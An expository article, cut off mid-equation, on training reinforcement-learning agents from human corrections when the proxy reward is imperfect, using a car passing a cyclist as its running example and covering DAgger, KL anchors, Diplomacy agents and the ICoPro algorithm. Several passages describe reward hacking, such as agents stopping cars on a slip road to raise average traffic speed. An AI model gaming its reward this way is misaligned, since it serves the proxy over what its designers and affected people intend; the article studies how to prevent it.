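# Learning the fine details of a task from the gap between human and agent actions when the reward is imperfect

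## What human corrections tell an agent that its reward does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a self-driving car, its own position and speed and those of nearby road users) and takes an action, such as turning the wheel. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

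Many algorithms do this by way of the Q-value. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy need only pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the best-known method of estimating them, works from single steps of experience. Suppose action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′. The algorithm then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards

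r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Nothing in this update depends on who chose a. The agent can therefore learn about its own best policy from steps that some other policy produced, which researchers call off-policy learning. In practice the agent keeps its past steps in a store, the replay buffer, and updates its Q-values on batches drawn at random from it, as *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) describes. A person who corrects an agent also produces steps of experience, and an off-policy agent can put them in the same store.

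### What the reward leaves out

Roy observes that a reward function typically fails to capture everything its designer values, because the agent encounters situations the designer did not picture while writing it. The designer therefore trains the agent on a proxy reward. It approximates the intended reward, which would describe the task perfectly but which nobody has written down. A fine detail is a feature of good behaviour that the main task does not require and that the proxy omits or weights wrongly.

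*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Nine of the reward functions allowed a comparison between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. Those are gross errors, but the paper also warns about missing attributes, which are closer to the fine details discussed here. A reward that counts progress and leaves out passengers' comfort gives the agent no reason to avoid harsh acceleration.

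Such flaws vary in how much harm they do, and one that is harmless in a weak agent may be harmful in a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a stand-in for the thing that mattered, and some measured the right thing in only part of the environment. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In one of those five, a simulated motorway junction, the proxy was the average speed of traffic and the true aim was short journeys. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that nobody on the main carriageway had to slow down for it.

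Suppose an agent is driving a car that comes up behind a cyclist. Its proxy reward is one point for each metre of road it covers, with a large deduction for a collision and no term for clearance, the room the car leaves when it passes. Under the British Highway Code, as quoted in Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph. An agent that passes at 0.9 metres hits nobody and loses no points. It even gains slightly, since the straight line is shorter than the detour. By the definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this makes the reward misspecified, because it does not rank the close pass and the wider one in the order the intended reward would. People also pass this closely. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) measured real passes with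 a camera on a bicycle and found a mean clearance of 169 centimetres and a minimum of 88, so what "the human would have done" depends on the driver.

Designers can add something like clearance to the reward. Noronha and Oh (2026), in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, compute how safe each state is when a car meets a cyclist and feed that number into the reward of a Q-learning agent. This works for a detail that somebody has thought of and can measure. But Knox and colleagues hold that a reward should measure outcomes and leave open how to achieve them, and they list bonuses for keeping away from other vehicles among the heuristics that can backfire. Clearance is partly a means of avoiding collisions, but a cyclist whom a car passes at 90 centimetres also has a worse and more dangerous ride even when nothing happens. Clearance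 therefore probably belongs in the intended reward, though few designers could say with confidence how much weight each centimetre should get. A human driver can move over without having to state that weight.

The agent can get this knowledge from the human-agent gap, the difference between what the agent did and what the person did in the same situation. A reward, penalty or training loss computed from that difference is a gap signal. Storing the person's drive in the replay buffer is not enough, because each stored step still carries the proxy reward, which is no higher for the wide pass than for the narrow one.

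### Recording the gap and measuring it

A person can reveal the gap by naming a better action afterwards, called the corrective action. For example, they might watch a recording and say that the car should have steered further out. They can also intervene by stopping the agent or taking control from it while it drives. Or they can edit a finished product, as a user does when rewriting an assistant's draft, and as a safety engineer would by dragging the car's planned path away from the cyclist before the car sets off.

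Human corrections carry different information depending on how they are collected. In driving, for example, a person who names the corrective action afterwards cannot feel the car respond. An intervention records both the corrective action and when the supervisor made it, but a supervisor who does not intervene may have approved of the agent's action or may have been looking elsewhere. An edit gives a complete corrected version, but it mixes the change that mattered with changes of taste.

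There are four common ways to turn a recorded correction into a number. One is to measure the distance between the human's action and the agent's, for instance in degrees of steering. Another is to use the timing of the intervention, since the agent's last actions before a takeover were presumably bad. Some methods use this timing as their only reward. A designer can also compare features of the resulting behaviour, such as clearance or smoothness, or compare the Q-values of the two actions.

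A constructed case with the cyclist shows that the four can disagree. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 20 metres short of drawing level with the cyclist. In the close pass, the agent drives straight on and would leave 0.9 metres, while the human would steer outwards by 2 degrees, which adds 0.7 metres of room over the 20 metres. In the sharp pass, the agent swings out by 6 degrees for just under 7 metres and then straightens up, while the human would again steer out by 2 degrees over the full 20 metres. Both end up 1.6 metres from the cyclist. Suppose also that the swerve startles the supervisor into grabbing the wheel, whereas a car going straight looks normal until it is nearly alongside. The Q-values are calculated for each manoeuvre as a single action, without discounting, and cover only the outward leg.

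| Measure of the gap | Close pass | Sharp pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between actions | 2° | 4° |
| Time until the human takes over | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Difference in clearance, had the agent carried on | 0.7 metres | none |
| Q-value of the human's action minus the agent's, under the proxy reward | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The sharp pass is the worse error if we judge by the distance between the human's and agent's actions, or if we treat an early takeover as a sign of a serious mistake. Judging by clearance instead makes the close pass worse. The Q-values give the strangest result, because under the proxy reward the human's correction of the close pass is itself a tiny mistake that loses about a centimetre of progress.

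The Q-value would be the best of the four measures if it came from the intended reward. If that reward took off ten points for any pass closer than 1.5 metres, the gap would be 9.99 in the close pass and 0.02 in the other. But anyone who had that reward would not need the corrections, and Q-values learned from the proxy do not reflect the details that the proxy omits. Comparing features avoids this problem only if the list of features includes clearance. If the list had contained only smoothness, the sharp pass would again have looked worse. Measuring the distance between actions requires neither a good reward nor a list of features, but it treats a harmless difference of style like a dangerous one.

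A gap signal differs from ratings and comparisons, two other kinds of human feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys both. To give ratings, a trainer watches the agent and scores its actions. The TAMER algorithm treats a rating as roughly the Q-value of the action under the policy the trainer has in mind, and COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. To give a comparison, a trainer sees two short trajectories (stretches of behaviour, often a second or two long) and picks the better one. A bad rating for the close pass doesn't show whether the car should have gone wider, slowed down or waited. A trainer comparing passes at 0.9 and 1.1 metres would pick 1.1, though both are too close. A correction shows what the agent should have done, but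 usually not how much better that would have been. It also requires a person who can do the task, not just judge it.

### Copying the human in the states the agent reaches

The oldest way of using human actions, behaviour cloning, uses no reward. An expert performs the task, the designer records pairs of states and actions, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. With enough good driving to copy, the car would pass cyclists at a proper distance without anyone having defined that distance.

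The expert always passed cyclists at about 1.6 metres, so the data contain no example of being alongside one at 1.1. If a small steering error takes the copy there, its next action is a guess, which may take the car closer still. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because an error at any step can spoil all the steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the policy had stayed in familiar states. In one of the paper's experiments, the expert was a planning program that played a Super Mario game and always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned player sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, where the expert had never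 been, and stayed there.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), presented at a conference in 2011, starts with a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The designer runs the policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it visited, adds those pairs to the dataset, retrains on all the data collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert may also take some of the decisions, with a probability β that shrinks over time. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because additional good laps were much like the earlier ones. With about 1,000 data points per round, DAgger had produced a driver that never fell off the track after 15 rounds.

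DAgger guarantees that, up to a constant, the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the training runs visit. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on, so it is a difference in Q-values. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if a single mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. The training loss does not include u. It measures only disagreement with the expert's action, so a disagreement that would hit the cyclist counts the same as one of equal size on an empty road.

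Some researchers doubt that compounding errors explain DAgger's success. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that the experiments in DAgger's favour typically do not isolate the effect of the loss function, and that the gains may have causes unrelated to the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) summarises that work as showing that, with a suitable loss, length may do no harm at all. This result applies to discrete choices, such as the words of a text. For continuous control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites proof that errors can grow exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure prevents it. Steering is continuous, so the case for consulting the human in the states the agent itself reaches looks strong for the car and much weaker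 for a language model.

But DAgger requires a human expert to keep steering while the car obeys them only some of the time, or never. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that drivers experience this as a lag in the controls and overcorrect, which gives the agent worse actions to learn from. In their human-gated version, the agent drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the agent. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries are added to the dataset.

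They tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. All three policies started from 10,000 of the expert's actions. In the test drives, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The distribution of the HG-DAgger policy's steering was also about 21 per cent closer to the human's than the DAgger policy's was. The researchers consider these drives too few to settle much. More recently, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses HG-DAgger to test how far compounding errors explain the behaviour of current robot policies. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) repeats the complaint about constant switching and describes newer set-ups in which the person feels the robot's motion through the controls and adds a correction without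 interrupting it.

Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of the takeovers to estimate which states were risky. Their agent is a group of neural networks, and they measured its doubt by how much the networks' outputs differed. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the entries to get a threshold. In simulation, drives that began in states below the threshold had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre, and drives that began above it had 7.5. The timing of the takeovers evidently carries information about risk, but HG-DAgger uses it only to assess the finished policy.

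In the cyclist example, this method can miss passes that are too close. The expert takes over when the car seems unsafe, and a steady pass at 0.9 metres may not seem unsafe until it is over, in which case the dataset gains nothing about clearance. DAgger would have had the expert label those states. Neither method uses the proxy reward, although it is a good guide to getting down the road. An agent that kept the reward for the main task and learned only the details from the human would need to copy the human less, but its designer would have to decide how many points of reward to deduct for a given departure from the human's actions.

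## Penalising the agent for differing from the human

The simplest rule makes the deduction proportional to the size of the departure. At each step the agent receives

r_new = r_proxy − λ · d(a_agent, a_human),

where d is the distance between the agent's action and the human's in the same state, and λ (lambda) is the price in points of one unit of distance. With λ = 0 the agent trains on the proxy reward alone. As λ grows, it turns into an imitator.

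Suppose the proxy now also deducts points for lost time, and a driver must wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic to give the cyclist more room. Passing at 0.5 metres earns 10.0 points, and passing at 1.5 metres, as the human does, earns 9.6. The two passes differ by one metre, so the penalty reduces the close pass to 10.0 − λ and leaves the wide one at 9.6. The agent learns to give the cyclist more room only if λ exceeds 0.4 points per metre.

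How the designer measures the difference between the two actions also matters. Suppose the proxy reward falls evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. If the penalty is proportional to the distance from the human's action, each extra centimetre of room lowers the proxy reward by 0.004 points and the penalty by 0.01λ, so the agent either moves out the whole way or not at all. If the designer squares the distance, the last few centimetres barely reduce the penalty, and the agent stops 0.2/λ metres short of the human. With λ = 1 it passes at 1.3 metres. A squared penalty therefore never quite teaches the detail, but it penalises small differences of style only lightly.

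### How large the penalty can be

People also make mistakes, and the agent is penalised for not copying them. At a junction further on, the human keeps a metre too far to the left, gets stuck behind a turning lorry and loses 3 points that the agent would have kept. If λ is above 3, the agent scores higher by following the human into the queue. Any λ between 0.4 and 3 makes it copy the wide pass but avoid the lorry. Behaviour cloning and DAgger, which use no reward, would copy both the wide pass and the mistake.

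The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose a detail costs c points of proxy reward to get right, and the human's action lies at distance d from the one the proxy favours. The agent adopts the human's action if λd > c. Suppose also that copying a mistake would cost m points, and that the mistake lies at distance e from the better action. The agent avoids it if λe < m. With many details and many mistakes, λ has to satisfy

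largest c/d among the details < λ < smallest m/e among the mistakes.

Where an action has consequences beyond the current step, c and m are differences in Q-value.

If the wide pass lowered the reward by 4 points instead of 0.4, λ would have to be above 4 and below 3, which is impossible. A compromise of λ = 3.5 would make things worse, because the agent would still pass the cyclist at half a metre (10.0 − 3.5 is more than 6.0) and would also join the queue behind the lorry.

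So the proxy reward can be wrong about the details, but only if the error is small compared with how strongly the reward discourages the human's mistakes. When no value of λ works, the designer can sometimes fix this by changing how distance is measured. Counting each metre of clearance beside a cyclist as two units lowers the threshold from 4 to 2, and any λ between 2 and 3 then works. But to make that change, the designer must already know that clearance matters, which is what the human was supposed to teach. A remedy that doesn't require this knowledge is to collect driving data from many people, since most of them will not end up behind the lorry.

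### Why ordinary reward shaping would not help

Designers have long added extra terms to rewards to speed up learning. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forwards earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth for ever, gaining 1 point each time.

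The standard cure comes from the paper those slides present, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back now loses those 3 points and going round in circles gains nothing. The paper proves that adding F lowers the best achievable Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. It also proves a converse, that any other addition (apart from rescaling the reward) may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

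In the cyclist example, this guarantee is a drawback. Suppose the designer makes the potential high when the car is well clear of the cyclist. The car gains points as it moves out and loses them again as it returns to its line. Without discounting, the total from these points depends only on where the car starts and ends, so the close pass still scores 0.4 higher. The close pass is the best policy under the proxy reward, so any method that teaches the detail has to change which policy is best. The penalty can do this because it depends on the action and the car never gets the points back. However, no theorem guarantees that the agent won't learn the wrong thing, which is why the range for λ matters.

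### Comparing the agent with a model of human behaviour

The penalty so far needs a human action for every state in which the agent trains. A model can supply it. The designer uses behaviour cloning to fit a policy τ, often called the anchor, which gives the probability τ(a) that a human would take action a in the current state. The agent's policy π is also a set of probabilities, and the usual measure of the difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

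KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The logarithm compares how often the agent takes an action with how often a human would, and the sum averages this over the actions the agent takes. If humans pass widely 90 per cent of the time and closely 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.11 for an agent that always passes widely and 2.30 for one that always passes closely. The divergence is infinite for an agent that sometimes does what humans never do.

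The agent now maximises its expected Q-value minus λ · KL(π‖τ). For a single decision, the solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. The result is log π(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant, or

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent starts with the human's action probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher reward. In the original cyclist example, with λ = 0.5, the odds in favour of the wide pass are (0.9/0.1) · exp(−0.4/0.5), or about 4 to 1, so the agent passes wide about 80 per cent of the time. It still passes closely about twice as often as people do, because the reward always favours the close pass.

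This version also changes which mistakes are dangerous. The table gives the probability that the agent does what the human did, for the two kinds of detail and for a mistake that loses 3 points, again with only two actions to choose from.

| Human's action | How often humans take it | Agent takes it, λ = 0.5 | Agent takes it, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail costing 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Detail costing 4 | 90% | 0.3% | 55% |
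| Mistake costing 3 | 10% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Mistake costing 3 | 90% | 2.2% | 67% |

A mistake that only a minority makes no longer limits λ, because even a very large penalty just brings the agent back to the human rate of 10 per cent. With λ = 2, the agent is more likely than not to choose the detail that loses a lot of reward, and the mistake stays rare. If nine drivers in ten make the mistake of joining the queue behind the lorry, learning the detail again conflicts with avoiding the mistake.

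The anchor also has to predict what people would do. Suppose the car meets a cyclist towing a trailer, which appears nowhere in the recordings, and the model gives each kind of pass a probability of one half. With λ = 0.5, the agent then passes closely 69 per cent of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that, with an idealised Bayesian imitator as the anchor, any simple event without precedent gives a KL-penalised agent an opportunity to follow a simple reward-maximising policy, and that more human data removes this opportunity extremely slowly. The paper still favours KL over total variation distance, a common alternative, because a finite KL divergence rules out any outcome that is impossible under the anchor.

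In these examples the costs were known, so λ was easy to choose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, approach the choice through the correlation r between the proxy and the intended reward, measured over the behaviour of a base policy such as a model of human driving. They prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower bound on how much the intended reward improves. The weight, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) state it in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, is

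λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87σ, and 0.99 gives 0.14σ. Nobody can compute r without the intended reward, so the designer has to guess it. There is a further difficulty with fine details. A detail such as clearance may account for very little of the variation in the intended reward, in which case r is close to 1 and the formula recommends a small penalty. The bound then protects the total and says little about the cyclist.

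The weight applies to a penalty on differences in the states and actions that the two policies visit over time, whereas the KL penalty above compares only their choices in a given state. Small differences in steering, for example, can add up to a very different position on the road. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising visited states gave a higher true reward than penalising actions in every environment. In some environments, it was hard to tune the action penalty to prevent reward hacking while still allowing much improvement. Liu and colleagues go further and train the agent against the worst intended reward that is consistent with a given r. Their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier method.

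### Human conventions in Diplomacy

The best-known early test of the KL penalty was in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders and reveal them simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's move. Winning almost always requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

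Programs for chess and Go become superhuman through self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play is not enough in Diplomacy. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads to a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. There is no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, because players can cooperate through many different conventions and humans use only a few. For example, agents that had to invent a language together would almost certainly not invent English. The score in Diplomacy measures exactly what the designers want, but an agent's score against its own copies is only a proxy for its score among people. DORA, an earlier agent trained entirely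 by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player variant but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

The earlier paper *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had added the penalty only while the agent planned its moves. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. Compared with planning without a penalty, a lighter penalty (λ = 0.001) raised the agent's score by about 5 per cent and its accuracy in predicting human moves by about 6 per cent.

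Bakhtin and colleagues used the penalty during self-play training too, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. On each turn, a network proposes up to 30 plausible actions for each player. The program then repeatedly simulates the turn, and in each round it sets a player's probabilities in proportion to

exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)),

where Q(a) is the average result of action a so far and κ shrinks towards zero. Once κ is negligible, this is the formula τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) again. The anchor τ is an imitation of human games and stays fixed throughout training.

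People differ in how closely they stick to habit, so the program draws λ at random for each player, from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. Scores run from 0 to 1, and at λ = 0.1 an extra 0.01 of expected score raises the odds of an action by about 10 per cent. At λ = 0.0001, the same gain makes the action almost certain. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it predicts human-like play from others but is only loosely tied to human habits itself. It is therefore an imperfect test of whether the penalty teaches an agent to act like a human, since much of the benefit came from predicting humans well.

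The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. In each game, one agent played with six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An average player would score about 14 per cent.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker penalty | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
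| BRBot | Best response to the human model | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents, and the margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that these results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap to DORA is much harder to attribute to luck. In a larger set of games among programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 29 and 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13. An agent that started as a copy of human play but trained without the penalty scored only 15 per cent and drifted further from human play as training went on, so starting from human behaviour is evidently not enough without something to keep the agent close to it.

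*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same method to the cooperative card game Hanabi, again with a fixed anchor to prevent drift. Later Diplomacy research produced Cicero, an agent that also negotiates in writing. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy, but it was still weak at persuasion and deception.

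### Half an hour of human driving

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to driving, which also has conventions. It trains simulated cars by self-play with a KL penalty and an additional reward of log τ(a) for each action, which amounts to the simple formula with −log τ(a) as the distance. On a benchmark of realistic traffic, its cars scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the large imitation model used as the anchor.

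In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how little human data would be enough. Their proxy reward only gives a car 1 point for reaching its destination and takes away 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They fitted an anchor to 30 minutes of human driving, then trained the agent for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced the rate of collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The cars also kept longer following distances, stopped cutting in and gave way at junctions.

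The condition on λ helps to explain why so little data was enough. Each step of delay shrinks the reward for arriving by 1 per cent, so the proxy favours faster trips. Unpenalised cars took 38 steps on average and penalised ones 64, which reduces the reward by about 0.16 points. A collision reduces it by a full point before discounting. Because the slower trip loses much less reward than the worst mistakes, a wide range of λ satisfies the condition.

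The anchor itself drove poorly. Among replayed human traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of drives, against 97 per cent for the agent trained with it. The reward evidently overrode most of the anchor's faults, though perhaps not all, because the share of drives in which the agent left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent with the penalty. On the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the agent's at-fault collision rate was 2.6 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent without the penalty. The replayed drivers could not react to the agent, so results in real traffic may differ.

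### When the human's action is a bad target

Averaging two good actions can produce a bad one. Suppose a pothole is in the middle of the lane, and half of all drivers steer a metre to the left of it while the other half steer a metre to the right. Driving straight on has an average squared distance of 1 from what people do. Steering left has an average of 2, because it matches half of the drivers exactly and is two metres from the rest. A squared penalty is therefore lower for hitting the pothole than for steering around it, so the agent avoids the pothole only if the proxy reward deducts more than λ points for hitting it.

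This problem comes more from squaring the distance than from penalising differences. With unsquared distance, all three paths have the same average distance from the human actions, so the choice between them depends on the proxy reward. If the penalty uses one person's correction of this drive, there is only one human action, so no averaging is needed. The KL version treats the alternatives as separate options. If the model gives 49 per cent probability to each side and 2 per cent to the middle, the penalty is 3.9λ for always driving straight and 0.7λ for always steering left.

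The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. KL(π‖τ) penalises the agent for doing what humans rarely do, so it can settle on one side. The reverse, KL(τ‖π), penalises it for neglecting anything humans do, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls this order "mode-covering". An agent whose steering follows a single bell curve would then have to stretch the curve over both sides, which puts its peak over the pothole. The reverse order also has a different solution, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives as π(a) proportional to τ(a)/(ν − Q(a)), where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the cyclist example, this gives the human's choice a probability of 75 per cent instead of 80.

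Cornelisse and colleagues use the reversed order, but their agent chooses among discrete steps and can give weight to both sides without favouring the middle. However, it chooses its forward movement and its turn independently. If some drivers wait behind a cyclist and others accelerate and swing out, the agent could in principle accelerate without swinging out.

A harder objection concerns agents that cannot do what the human does. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of building a tower of blocks. A skilled person stacks quickly, and the tower stands 99 times in 100. A clumsier agent that stacks at that speed knocks it over every time. The agent ought to work slowly, but the person never does, so it has no example of slow stacking to imitate. It does have a few examples of fast stacking that ends in collapse, and copying those is the closest it can come to human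 behaviour.

The argument is strong against pure imitation. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that an agent which cannot match the expert must make some errors and has to try things out in its environment to learn which errors are serious. A proxy reward gives the agent that information. If a standing tower is worth 10 points and slow stacking is one unit away from fast stacking, the agent will stack slowly to keep the tower standing whenever λ is below 10. Copying the person's speed would be a mistake for this agent, and avoiding it puts an upper limit on λ, as avoiding any other mistake does.

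The reply fails when the proxy reward does not reflect the harm either. For example, a car with imprecise steering might aim to pass a cyclist at 1.5 metres but sometimes come within 0.9. It would do better to stay behind until the road is wide enough. The human steers well and never waits, so the penalty treats waiting as a large departure, and the proxy deducts points for the delay. Both terms therefore favour a pass that the car cannot make safely, and no value of λ corrects this. For such cases, Christiano suggested that the person demonstrate something within the agent's abilities, here waiting behind the cyclist. He conceded that this may be harder than doing the task well, because the person has to know what the agent cannot do.

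## Corrected actions combined with an imperfect reward in Atari and highway driving

Corrective actions for a small share of the agent's states take less work to collect than a human action for every state. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present ICoPro, an algorithm built around such sparse corrections. They assume that the proxy reward is flawed and that the human labeller sometimes names a bad action.

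ICoPro turns the gap between the labeller's and agent's actions into a training loss on the agent's Q-values, so the reward doesn't change. The agent chooses from a finite list of actions, and each correction trains it to give the labeller's action the highest Q-value.

### From one correction to a changed policy

ICoPro cycles through three phases, starting with data collection. The agent acts for a few thousand steps (5,000 in most of the Atari games) and stores each step with its proxy reward. The program then takes short segments from this play, 25 steps long in Atari and 10 on the highway, and shows some of them to the labeller. For each segment, the labeller can pick one state and name a better action, or pass if nothing needs correcting. The program stores each correction separately as a state-action pair, with no reward or next state because nobody has carried out the action.

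In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent ignores the reward and trains on all the corrections collected so far. For a state s in which the labeller named the action a_L, the margin loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_L, a)] − Q(s, a_L),

where l is zero for the labeller's action and a fixed margin C for every other action. The loss reaches zero when a_L is ahead of all its rivals by at least C, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.05.

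Suppose the car is behind the cyclist and can pass closely, pass widely or wait. The agent values these actions at 10.0, 9.6 and 9.0 points, and the labeller chooses the wide pass. Adding the margin of 0.05 to the close pass, the highest-valued alternative, gives 10.05, so the loss is 10.05 − 9.6 = 0.45. Training lowers the value of the close pass and raises the value of the wide pass at the same rate, until they reach 9.775 and 9.825. The wide pass is then 0.05 ahead and the loss is zero. Waiting keeps its value of 9.0 because the loss includes only the labeller's action and the highest-valued alternative. This arithmetic assumes that the agent stores its values in a table. In a neural network, each change also shifts the values in similar states, so a few corrections can affect many situations. Fine-tuning stops once the agent would choose the labeller's action in 98 per cent of the corrected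 states.

The loss ignores how far apart two actions are, so it suits discrete actions, such as joystick moves, better than continuous ones. If steering were continuous, a correction to 2 degrees would require 2 degrees to score higher than 2.1 degrees by the full margin, even though a passenger couldn't tell the two apart.

Margins of this kind are older than ICoPro. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, used them to learn from expert examples that were few or inaccurate. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, credit their formula to Piot, Geist and Pietquin's *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations* (2014). Their agent, DQfD, first trained on recordings of people playing Atari games. The recordings contain only the actions the players took, so the Q-values of the other actions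 are arbitrary guesses. Q-learning takes a maximum over the actions, so it would pass the highest guess back to earlier states. The margin loss prevents this by keeping the Q-values of the untried actions below that of the action the player took.

DQfD scored better than a comparable agent without recordings over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games, and in 14 games it eventually beat the best recording. Hester and colleagues took the game's reward as given and used the recordings mainly to speed up learning. In ICoPro, the reward may be wrong, and the action the agent has not tried is usually the one the labeller recommends.

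The agent tries that action in the next round of play, and in the third phase, propagation, it learns from the result. It trains on its stored steps by ordinary Q-learning with the proxy reward, while the margin loss still applies. Suppose the agent in Pong, a table-tennis game, keeps missing low balls, and a labeller says "move down" in one such state. After fine-tuning, the agent moves down there, returns the ball and wins the point 15 steps later. Q-learning raises the value of the last of those steps towards 1, the value of the step before towards 0.99, and so on back to the corrected state, where moving down is now worth about 0.86. Earlier states also gain value, so the agent learns to be near the bottom of the screen in time, although no labeller told it to.

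Updating one step at a time would make this slow, so ICoPro adds a second Q-learning loss that sums the rewards over n steps, with n = 20 in most games. This carries the reward back to the corrected state in a single update. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the n-step loss has no proper theoretical basis for this type of agent, since the stored steps may include actions the agent would no longer choose. They use it because it spreads the corrections faster.

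With a fine detail such as clearance, no reward ever arrives to confirm the correction. If the agent has often tried both passes, Q-learning pulls their values back towards 10.0 and 9.6. Let m be the weight of the margin loss relative to the squared error in the Q-values. Until the margin is satisfied, the total loss is

(Q_close − 10.0)² + (Q_wide − 9.6)² + m · (Q_close + 0.05 − Q_wide).

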